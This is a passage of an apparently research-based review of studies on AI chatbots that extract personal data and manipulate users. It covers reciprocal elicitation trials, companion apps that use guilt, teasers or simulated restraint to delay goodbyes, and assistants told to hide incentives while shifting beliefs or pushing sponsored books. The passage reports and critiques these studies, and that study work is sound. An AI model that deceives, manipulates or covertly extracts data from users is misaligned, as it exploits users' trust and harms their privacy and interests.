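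Participants thought that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and that their requests were less relevant and less justified. They expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit one. One said it felt like being "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

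Many of those who felt uneasy protected themselves by lying. One participant gave the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Others gave vague answers, such as a continent instead of a country. People who talked to the reciprocal chatbot were about as unlikely to report giving false data as those who talked to the benign one.

The researchers checked these reports against details that participants had already given Prolific, such as age, gender and country. They took a random sample of 70 people who said they had given false data and 70 who said they had not. They could check 41 people in the first group, and 40 of them had given false data. They could check 20 in the second, and 17 of them had given details that matched. Most of the people they could check had therefore told the truth about whether they gave false data, which makes the survey answers more credible.

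The 40 verified cases are less informative about the rate of lying. People told the benign chatbot very little, so its three cases might be a large share of the facts it received. The reciprocal chatbot also received fewer facts than the direct one, which would somewhat lower its count of false ones. Prolific's records could confirm someone's age but not a miscarriage or a debt. The pattern is still clear enough, since the direct and user-benefit chatbots drew more lies in both the survey and the checks.

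### Which chatbot was "most effective"

In this trial, sympathy drew out less personal data than blunt questions, but many summaries report that the friendly chatbot obtained the most. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press release from the university where three of the four researchers worked, calls the reciprocal strategies the most effective way to extract information. HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a post about the study from the researchers' own lab, lists empathy and reciprocity among the strategies that "worked especially well".

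In the abstract, Zhan and colleagues describe the social strategies as the most effective "while minimizing perceived risks", which makes sense only if effectiveness includes going unnoticed. Later in the paper, they write more precisely that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data".

Whether that makes the reciprocal chatbot the best choice for a data collector depends on what the data is for. A fraudster who needs a real name and employer would care about accuracy, as would anyone who wants the victim to return. A company building rough advertising profiles might prefer more answers, even if some are false. The paper doesn't estimate how many true items each chatbot obtained per conversation, which one would need to know to settle the question.

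The ratings matter more than the totals for the design of companions. People who can tell that a chatbot is prying can lie, change the subject or leave, as many did with the direct and user-benefit chatbots. The reciprocal chatbot obtained personal data without provoking these reactions. Its users trusted it about as much as users of the benign one trusted theirs, though a trial with about 125 people per type of chatbot could have missed a small difference.

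The same press release is the source of the claim that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. King's College London doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or which chatbots it compares, and the number doesn't appear in the text of the paper. The paper's statistical tests compare how participants rank from least to most disclosing, so they can show that one group disclosed more than another but not how many times more. Ratios are also a poor measure here because the benign chatbot obtained almost nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero can make even modest disclosure look enormous.

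### Chatbot against web form

A company can also ask for personal data with a form, so Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people and offered them one to fill in before a promised chat. According to the form, giving personal details was optional and would make the chatbot's replies more personal. Only 12 people (24%) gave any information. The researchers compared the 50 with two groups from the trial, both using the larger Llama model. In those groups, 39 of the 40 people who had talked to the user-benefit chatbot gave personal information, as did 40 of the 43 who had talked to the reciprocal one.

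(The researchers chose these two groups as the most successful at obtaining disclosures. That is hard to square with the overall result, where the direct chatbot collected more than the reciprocal one, unless the reciprocal chatbot benefited especially from the larger model.)

People also gave the chatbots fuller answers than they gave the form. Three people answered the form's open question, and one wrote "I like country music". In the trial, someone who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice also told it how the couple had met at 16 and that a parent still opposed the marriage. Of the 12 people who filled in any of the form, four gave false information, including all three who completed every field.

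The gap is so large that some of it is surely real, but the comparison between the form and the chatbots isn't fair. The researchers recruited the form group separately rather than assigning people at random. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, while the chatbots had no such button and could keep asking over many turns. Anyone who made a single remark about a hobby counted as having disclosed something to a chatbot. The researchers also compared the share of people who completed the whole form (6%) with the share of questions people answered in the chats (more than 80%), which are different measures.

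A better interpretation is that people can refuse a whole form with one click but must refuse a chatbot's questions one at a time, usually just after it has helped them. A fairer test would add a "skip personal questions" button to the chatbot and count how many people press it.

### What the larger model changed

The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), obtained more personal information than either small model, which had 7 and 8 billion. Participants thought it asked for too much, but they didn't see it as a greater privacy risk or trust it less.

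This doesn't show that bigger models are more persuasive. The Mistral model usually asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges and then only answered questions, so it obtained less partly because it stopped asking. The large Llama model often asked several questions at once, and one participant suggested "one at a time maybe?" Some of its advantage may therefore come from following instructions and asking more. It was also better at conversation. When someone joked about dancing with squirrels, it joined in, offered facts about squirrels and asked whether the person lived with family or roommates.

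The trial included only one large model, so the effect of size can't be separated from that model's other characteristics. All three models are also well behind today's. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the three responded much as GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o is now old too. Newer models follow long instructions better and keep conversations more natural, which could make a malicious chatbot more effective. They might also refuse malicious instructions more often.

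### From the study to real life

People who work through Prolific have reasons to cooperate. Zhan and colleagues accepted only those who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, a group used to doing what researchers ask. They also removed 30 people who had barely interacted with their chatbot, some of whom may have been avoiding its questions. In ordinary life, those people would close the app. Participants may also have felt safe because a university was running the study.

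On the other hand, many participants lied to the chatbot about details the researchers could look up in Prolific's records, so they did not treat the conversation as harmless. Participants also said they would be about as willing to share the same information with a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT. The participants had no personal reason to confide, unlike someone who opens a companion app after a break-up. The trial could therefore overstate how readily people answer a stranger's questions and understate how much they tell a chatbot they turn to for comfort.

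Even the ordinary details that participants disclosed could identify them. Participants had agreed that their conversations might be published with names and addresses removed. Zhan and colleagues had planned to do this, but decided against it because the remaining details, such as the dates of someone's degree, promotion and change of job, could be enough.

The reciprocal chatbot also combined several tactics, including sympathy, which is often harmless, and a promise of confidentiality, which may be false. It told stories about other people, whereas Moon's computer disclosed information about itself. The trial can't show which tactic made people truthful and trusting. If courtesy and relevant questions caused most of the effect, a rule against false promises would barely reduce it. A trial that added one tactic at a time could measure how much each contributes.

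### A targeted follow-up

In the closest follow-up, *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University tested chatbots that sought a particular kind of personal information while helping with study, work or everyday life. The 84 participants, mostly young people with technical backgrounds, each held nine short conversations in Chinese. The chatbot that used manipulative tactics obtained at least one item of the information it sought in 62% of conversations, compared with 20% for a chatbot that sought the information without those tactics.

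Zhang and colleagues describe this as an increase of 205%, but elsewhere in the paper they put the comparison chatbot's success rate at 33%, which would reduce the increase to roughly 90%. They also divided the participants among 14 combinations of tactics and goals, which leaves only about six people in each if the groups were equal. Both problems make the size of the increase less believable than its direction.

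The follow-up also suggests that chatbots can obtain more sensitive information than hobbies and job titles. Chatbots that sought authenticating information, a category that includes identity numbers and login details, obtained some in 44% of conversations, while chatbots with no particular target obtained none. However, the researchers did not check whether answers were true, because they wanted to protect participants' anonymity. Participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information, but in Zhan and colleagues' trial people often lied when a chatbot asked for too much.

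The two studies largely agree on trust. The most successful chatbot in Zhang and colleagues' study was rated at least as highly as the comparison chatbot. Some participants took its questions as a sign that it was trying to help, and one found it hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. A fixed rule offered some protection. When one participant declined to share a work password because company policy forbade it, the chatbot went back to the task.

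Zhang and colleagues compared models that worked only in the background, while GPT-4o wrote the replies in every conversation. They found no effect of model size, which seems to contradict the earlier trial, but this result is weak evidence about whether people would disclose more to a larger model.

### Five days instead of twenty minutes

An AI companion can get to know someone over months, but neither of these studies followed people for longer than a session or a series of short chats. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial from Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day. None of these chatbots was meant to extract data.

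Participants disclosed more as the days went by, whichever chatbot they had. The number of opinions, feelings, experiences and facts they shared rose by about 0.16 per session with the chatbot without memory and 0.25 with the one with memory. By the fifth day, that added about 0.6 disclosures per conversation without memory and one with it, where the average was just over three. Each day had its own topic, which may explain part of the general rise, but not why it was steeper with memory, because all groups discussed the same topics.

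The effect of memory is small and somewhat uncertain. The evidence comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the difference in average disclosures between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, remembering a user's bad week is an ordinary product feature. If it leads people to reveal more even when nobody intends it to, an operator who wanted more data could get some just by switching memory on.

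Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the week went on, but those whose chatbot had a memory gave much the same ratings as everyone else. Akbulut and colleagues caution that they have not yet analysed how sensitive the extra disclosures were, so people may have shared more small facts without becoming more intimate. Either way, a survey that asks users how much they confided could miss an increase that is visible in the transcripts.

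After five days, participants were also more willing to accept that people share intimate information with AI. This attitude shifted more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from chatbots. The shift occurred in all three groups, and the researchers detected no effect of memory or profiles on it. It happened even though they had tried to keep the conversations calm. In a two-day pilot, the chatbot had sometimes made conversations more emotional unprompted, so they changed its instructions to stop it, which a companion's operator might have no reason to do.

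## Experiments on steering decisions and delaying goodbyes

Besides collecting facts, operators can use a chatbot's rapport with people to keep them talking, change their beliefs or sell them something. Researchers have run randomised experiments on all three. The effects on purchases and on the number of messages people send are large. The evidence that personal disclosures make people easier to steer is much weaker.

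### Goodbye as a signal

When Daniel said goodnight, Mira reproached him for leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how often real companions do something similar and whether it works.

People close most apps without a word, but they sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a companion for wellbeing. The share was 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from their earlier study of loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest did. Some of that increase is probably an artefact, because the software searched every message and a longer conversation has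 more messages that could contain one of the phrases.

A user who says goodbye shows that they are about to leave, and the app still has time to reply. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that a company whose app makes money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment.

### The audit of six apps

To find out how companions reply, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the authors sorted them by hand, with almost perfect agreement. (The abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps were real. Nobody was actually trying to leave.)

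They found six manipulative tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out (a teaser) | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
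| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the previous subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative (37.4%). Flourish produced none in 200 replies.

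Some reports give 43% instead, because De Freitas and colleagues use that number in their abstract. They don't explain why it differs from their results. Leaving out Chai would give 347 of 800 replies, or 43.4%, so the abstract may come from a draft without Chai's figures, but that is a guess. The lower figure is better to use because it follows from the counts in the paper. A newer abstract says "over one-third". It appears in two announcements of talks by De Freitas, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

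The most common tactic is also the most debatable, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. But even if no reply that used it counted as manipulative, about a quarter of the five apps' replies still would.

Role-play is a bigger complication. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and on Character.AI users create the characters. A user who created a jealous vampire may have intended it to seize people's arms. Such a reply could still keep someone in the app, but it is weaker evidence of what the company wanted.

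Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Its clean record shows that a companion app can let people leave without trying to delay them, but it is harder to say whether its business model is the reason. Chai carries advertising, which rewards long sessions, yet it had a lower rate than Replika, which had no ads. Chai and Flourish had the two lowest rates, and they were also the only apps where the researchers could start conversations automatically through a programming interface, so the method may account for part of the difference.

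### What "up to 14 times" measures

The audit couldn't show whether these replies keep people in the app. To test that, De Freitas and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 3,458 American adults after exclusions (3,300 in the abstract).

In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that their required time was over and had them send one of three ready-made goodbyes. The researchers randomised only Jessie's next message, which was either a neutral goodbye or one of the tactics in the table, except for ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

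All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. People who received a neutral goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages, or about one for every four people. The teaser was the most effective tactic, with an average of 3.60, while the averages for the other four ranged from 0.93 to 1.59. The famous figure comes from the teaser's increase, which is a little over 14 times the neutral average, but the baseline is close to zero, as with the "12.5 times" claim about disclosure.

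With the teaser, people stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16 and wrote 17 words instead of 2. Some of the increase comes from the tactic itself, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to ask what it is.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite. One person, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after 8 pm. Others were less patient, and one told a pleading Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol".

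Much of this extra "engagement" therefore consists of people trying to leave a second time. The researchers did not count disclosure, which is different from engagement. A companion that keeps someone for another minute has more time to ask personal questions, but Jessie was not set up to collect personal information.

### Curiosity and anger

People might also stay because they are having a good time, which would make it harder to call the tactics manipulative. So after the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how enjoyable they had expected further conversation to be. The researchers then checked which feelings each reply raised and whether people who felt them more strongly stayed longer.

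Curiosity explained part of the teaser's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of the effect of all five tactics on messages and words, but not on time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects.

The next experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the teaser and the neutral goodbye. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the teaser and 51 after the neutral goodbye, while enjoyment averaged about 57 after both. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the teaser almost certainly caused the extra curiosity. There is weaker evidence that curiosity then made people stay, because it rests on a correlation. People who were more curious also tended to expect more enjoyment, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

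That experiment also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The teaser worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it needs hardly any rapport.

But the participants had no history with Jessie, and they said goodbye in response to a pop-up instruction. Their situation differs greatly from that of someone who has talked to Replika every night for a year. According to Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Guilt might well keep such people from leaving, and the researchers themselves doubted that it would have much effect in a single short chat. But a long-term user may also have learned to ignore a companion's usual complaints. Ten extra minutes of small talk can't show which effect is stronger.

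### What the tactics cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an AI companion from a fictional company and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. After a neutral reply, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46. It rose to 74 when the companion physically held the user back, 70 when it pleaded that it needed them, and 60 when it pressed them for an answer. The physical restraint and the pleading also made people more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued, though the averages stayed below 40.

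The teaser did no detectable harm to the company. The intention to quit averaged 43, and people were no more likely to warn others about the app. They rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently not by enough to put them off. If real users react the same way, companies have a commercial reason to drop the arm-grabbing messages and keep the teaser.

However, these are reactions to one imagined exchange, and a companion that had "one more thing" to say every night might become tiresome. The newer abstract from Harvard VPAL adds a finding missing from the 2025 paper, that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This only helps people who notice the manipulation, and De Freitas says in an interview with Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting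 it when a companion uses the teaser.

### Assistants with a hidden incentive

A user who stays another minute loses very little. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant with a hidden incentive can change what people believe, which is potentially more serious.

They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question about money, health, work or study, privacy, or relationships, and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

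The researchers randomised the assistant's instructions. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant. Others talked to one with a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user emotionally dependent, promoting sponsored products or drawing out unnecessary personal details. A third group talked to one with a prosocial hidden incentive, such as encouraging the user to seek support from other people or to share less data. Assistants with either kind of incentive were told to conceal it. At every turn, the software offered them three tactics, such as guilt, scarcity or an appeal to authority, and they could use one or none. Within each group, half of the assistants also received a profile of the participant.

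When the assistant had a harmful incentive, people's beliefs moved about 10 points in the direction the incentive favored. They moved by 1 or 2 points on average with a neutral assistant, and there was no reliable change with a prosocial incentive. As Shen and colleagues point out, people may already have agreed with the prosocial positions, which would leave little room to move. The difference therefore doesn't mean that bad advice is inherently more persuasive.

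(They also report an average shift of 5.8 points for all the assistants with a hidden incentive. The group averages only produce that figure if the sign of the prosocial results is reversed, so the comparison between harmful and neutral assistants is easier to trust.)

Ten points is an average, and individuals varied widely. Participants rated their beliefs straight after the chat, so the study can't show how many still held the new view a week later or acted on it. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found changes of about the same size, but it counted movement in any direction, so it doesn't confirm that harmful incentives have a larger effect.

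Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and others in which assistants with hidden manipulative goals steered people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Assistants given only a hidden goal were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies.

### Selling sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most convincing experiment on purchases. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random, so they were no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including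 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

If people had ignored sponsorship entirely, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book. The results depended on what the system did:

| System | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | Not given here |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | Not given here |
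| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The search page and the neutral chatbot made no sales pitch, and participants who used them could hardly ever identify the promoted books. The fairest comparison is between the neutral and persuading chatbots, because they had the same interface and listed the books in the same order. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. Labeling the books "Sponsored" made no statistically significant difference either.

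The persuading chatbots praised the sponsored books, wrote much more about them and added caveats to the others, but they seldom lied outright. Shoppers chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot described the alternatives least favorably. They would have trouble spotting this tactic because a lukewarm description of a rival book looks like honest advice.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as a sign that they were genuinely convinced. But only about a third of participants kept their book, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most people evidently didn't care much which book they got, and it is easier to change someone's mind about something they hardly want. The experiment shows that a chatbot can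 steer a casual choice between similar products. Steering someone towards an expensive loan may be harder, but it would do far more damage.

### From disclosure to steering

Daniel told Mira that he owes £6,000 on a card his wife doesn't know about. If Mira's operator earned commission on loans, Mira could recommend one that sends no letters to the house. While discussing it, Daniel might mention his salary, which would help Mira to choose the next offer. In such a loop, each disclosure makes the steering more precise, and the steering leads to further disclosures. The evidence for its links is uneven:

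| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot can draw out personal facts | The trials by Zhan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues | Tested in randomised trials |
| A chatbot tailors its persuasion to the user | Salvi and colleagues found more personalised descriptions of sponsored books | Observed in transcripts |
| Tailoring makes the persuasion work better | A correlation in the book experiment, but no effect in the experiment by Shen and colleagues | Tested, with mixed results |
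| Steering leads to further disclosure | None of these experiments measured it | Assumed |

The loop depends most on the third link. In the book experiment, persuading chatbots personalised their descriptions of sponsored books more often than those of other books, by 65 percentage points. Conversations with more personalisation were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. However, the experiment did not control when the chatbots personalised, so personalisation may not have caused those choices. A reader who explains their tastes at length gives the chatbot more to personalise with and may also be easier to please.

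Shen and colleagues randomised whether the assistant had a profile of the participant, and this personalisation made almost no difference. With a harmful incentive, beliefs moved 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 points without it. The earlier research they cite is mixed. In a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others, messages tailored to people's psychological traits were more persuasive, but in another study that year, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, tailoring political messages added little.

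This result counts against the idea that any personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out the loop. The profile came from a questionnaire about things like age, income, personality and values, and the assistant was not allowed to mention it openly. Knowing that Daniel is an introvert is much less useful to a lender than knowing that he is hiding a debt from his wife. Assistants without a profile could still read whatever the participant typed during the chat. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few points.

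These experiments show that a chatbot can steer people without personal information about them. An assistant with no profile of the user changed beliefs about as much as one with a profile, and a chatbot can disparage a rival book without knowing anything about the reader. Limiting the data that operators collect would protect people's privacy, but it would not by itself stop a chatbot from promoting whatever its operator is paid to sell.

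The idea that steering users leads them to disclose more has the least evidence. It is plausible because people in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues disclosed more as the days went by, and a companion that delays goodbyes has more time to ask questions. But users who feel pressured may become guarded, as many did with the blunter chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much people reveal after a companion persuades them to stay.

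## What conversation records and users' own accounts show

The longest disclosure experiment lasted only five days, and its participants talked to a chatbot that researchers had set up. To learn what people tell chatbots in ordinary life, researchers can read past conversations or interview the people who had them. A transcript preserves what someone typed but not why. People can give their reasons in an interview, but they may misremember them or may never have known them.

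### ChatGPT histories from 300 people

European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which for ChatGPT users includes their saved conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request this copy and paid them $5 to donate the conversations. About half of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. They donated about 138,000 conversations containing 825,000 turns, each consisting of one user message and ChatGPT's reply.

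The donors had written most of these messages before they heard of the study, so they had little reason to censor themselves. Earlier researchers mostly had to use collections such as WildChat, which came from a free chatbot service whose users knew that others would see their conversations. *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 study by Niloofar Mireshghallah and others, provides the earlier baseline. It used such collections and found personal details even in tasks such as translation, where people may paste in a private document without thinking of it as confiding.

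Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the turns by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an expert advisor, an assistant that follows instructions, or a companion on an equal footing. GPT-4o also searched the user's messages for personal data as European law defines it, which includes names, locations, and information about health and religion.

More than 35% of companion turns contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% of advisor and assistant turns, but companion turns made up only 14% of the total. These figures suggest that roughly three-quarters of the turns with personal data came from people who wanted advice or a task done. Much of that data was probably necessary for what they asked. More than half of the conversations about job applications and email drafts contained personal data, and a CV is hard to write without it.

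Disclosure also became more common over time. In 2023, between 60% and 70% of participants revealed something personal in a given month; later, more than 90% did. The share using ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Both measures count anyone who sent even one such message in a month, so they would rise even if people just chatted more. Companion use grew more modestly as a share of the average participant's messages, from 5.7% to 9.1%.

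### Why companion turns contain more personal data

The gap between 35% and 20% could mean that a companionable manner draws people out, or that people with more to say choose that kind of conversation. Role-play made up 43% of companion use and mental health another 24%. Someone who wants to talk about their depression will reveal health information to almost any listener, and may adopt a chatty tone because of the subject.

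The labels also overlap. GPT-4o applied the companion label to social or empathetic exchanges, and it counted feelings and facts about family as personal data. A message about an argument with a sister would tend to get both labels, regardless of what ChatGPT had said beforehand.

A few heavy users may also account for some of the gap. Companion turns made up 14% of the whole collection but 9% of the average participant's turns in mid-2025, which suggests that heavy users produced a large share of them. If those users are unusually open, they would raise the rate for companion turns even if ChatGPT's manner had no effect. A fairer test would compare the same person discussing the same topic in different kinds of conversation.

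GPT-4o also made mistakes. When two of the researchers checked 50 conversations by hand, it had labelled the relationship correctly 72% of the time and personal data 79% of the time. Random mistakes would usually make the gap look smaller than it is. Role-play could make it look larger, because GPT-4o was given only the user's messages when it searched for personal data and might have counted a character's life story as the user's own.

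To donate their logs, people needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the figure of more than 90% describes committed users. They also had to be willing to give strangers their chat history for a few dollars. People with the most to hide probably declined, and those who took part could have deleted chats first. Donated logs may therefore contain more disclosure than a typical user's logs and still lack the most sensitive conversations.

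### What the chatbot wrote just before

Karnam and colleagues partly investigated what prompted the disclosures. They used GPT-4o to check whether ChatGPT had ended its message with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user had responded to it as asked. Users did so in 18% of turns and ignored or declined the question or request in 25%. In the rest, ChatGPT made no such attempt. Users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o's release and in almost half afterwards.

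Users followed ChatGPT's suggestions most often when they treated it as a companion (42% of conversations, compared with 34% for an assistant and 25% for an advisor). Personal data appeared in about 60% of the conversations where the user followed a suggestion, and in about 40% of those where ChatGPT made suggestions but the user didn't follow them.

This looks like elicitation, but the comparison has three weaknesses. Supplying information requested in ChatGPT's replies counted as going along, so the two measures overlap. A long conversation also gives the user more chances to follow a suggestion and to reveal something. And the coding treats all follow-up questions alike, whether they are about the size of a room or the name of someone's ex-husband.

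A more useful code would describe the chatbot's message immediately before each disclosure. The chatbot may have asked nothing, asked for a fact that the task required, or asked for one that the task didn't require. It may have told a story about itself, promised secrecy or repeated a question that the user had declined. In Daniel's conversation with Mira, this code would separate his sleeplessness, which he volunteered, from the £6,000 debt, which he revealed after Mira's invented confession. Researchers would also have to count the invented confessions that weren't followed by a disclosure to tell whether such confessions elicit disclosures.

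Even this coding would not prove cause and effect, because a chatbot is more likely to ask about feelings when the user already sounds upset. Model updates can provide better evidence, because when a company replaces its default model, the chatbot's behavior changes for everyone on the same day while the users stay the same. If the new model asks more questions and the same people suddenly reveal more about the same subjects, the questions are a likely cause. GPT-4o's release is an imperfect case because it also brought better voice conversation, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken turns but only 14% of other turns.

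### Confiding and well-being

In the Stanford study *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions.

Estimates of how many of these people use Character.AI for companionship depend heavily on the method. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their favourite chatbot in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The paper also gives a figure of 48% for donors whose main reason was something else, but both figures can be right only if most donors came mainly for companionship, which seems unlikely. A survey limited to main purposes will therefore miss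 a lot of confiding.

People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among those more willing to confide in chatbots. The researchers measured everything at one point in time, so the results can't show whether confiding in a companion harms people. They point out that unhappy people may seek companionship from chatbots and tell them more. People with fewer close friends and relatives were indeed more willing to confide.

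The result is also not very solid. It comes from a questionnaire about willingness to disclose, not the donated chats. When the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead of their stated main reason, the link with disclosure was no longer statistically significant.

The chats are better evidence of what people confide. Among conversations with a high level of disclosure, 61% concerned emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Donors chose which chats to share, so they may have left out the most embarrassing ones or picked the most eventful. The researchers adjusted their well-being analysis for differences between people who donated and people who didn't, but this cannot correct for the chats that donors withheld.

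### What a reader can infer

Counting only the facts that people state understates what a company could learn about them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference using 240 synthetic conversations, none of which involved real users. They took profiles from an American health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about feeling low. They told Claude to speak briefly, keep personal matters private and deflect questions that seemed too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile, then read each finished conversation and guessed 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

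On average, GPT-5.4 got a third of the 21 facts right with one guess and 41% with three. In the worst case, it recovered 15 facts about a 43-year-old health worker and mother with anxiety and depression. It identified at least one of six sensitive mental-health facts in 239 of the 240 conversations. That count is generous because it allows three guesses, and one of the six facts, the person's level of distress, has only three possible values. But even with one guess, the model correctly identified people's mental-health conditions in more than nine in ten conversations.

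Wang and colleagues compared their invented users with clients in real counselling transcripts. Both groups revealed about nine of the 21 facts per conversation, but they tended to reveal different facts. The severity of a person's depression came through in 86% of synthetic conversations and 27% of real ones, while the person's sex came through in 25% of synthetic conversations and 86% of real ones. Claude apparently played a patient by talking about symptoms, while real clients mention a husband or a pregnancy in passing. The study therefore probably overstates how much a real chat would reveal about mental health and understates how easily it would identify the speaker.

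Synthetic users can't show what persuades a person to confide, because disclosure carries no risk for them. They do show why it is hard for people to protect themselves by watching what they say. In both the real and synthetic transcripts, longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, so a user can disclose a lot to Mira without a long relationship.

### Feeling understood by something that doesn't care

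Finding out why people disclose personal information requires asking them. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 American chatbot users, conducted in the summer of 2025. The five researchers, four of them at Duke University, advertised the study as being about empathy and did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

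The participants defined empathy as understanding a person's situation, sharing their emotion, caring about them, expressing support and helping. Most thought a chatbot could not share an emotion or care about anyone, and almost all regarded its empathy as a programmed imitation. Yet almost all also said they told chatbots more when they perceived empathy, and some had talked to them about grief or trauma.

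They opened up mainly because they felt the chatbot understood them. One man said that a chatbot "brought up stuff that I didn't even mention" and had worked out why he felt as he did. That made him willing to explain more, perhaps even about his past. One woman talked to a chatbot at length after her father's death. It remembered earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense.

Some users found it easier to open up because the chatbot had no real feelings. One participant could say more to ChatGPT because there was no risk of embarrassment in front of a computer program. This fits the experiment in *It's Only a Computer*, where people were less afraid of being judged if they believed no human was involved.

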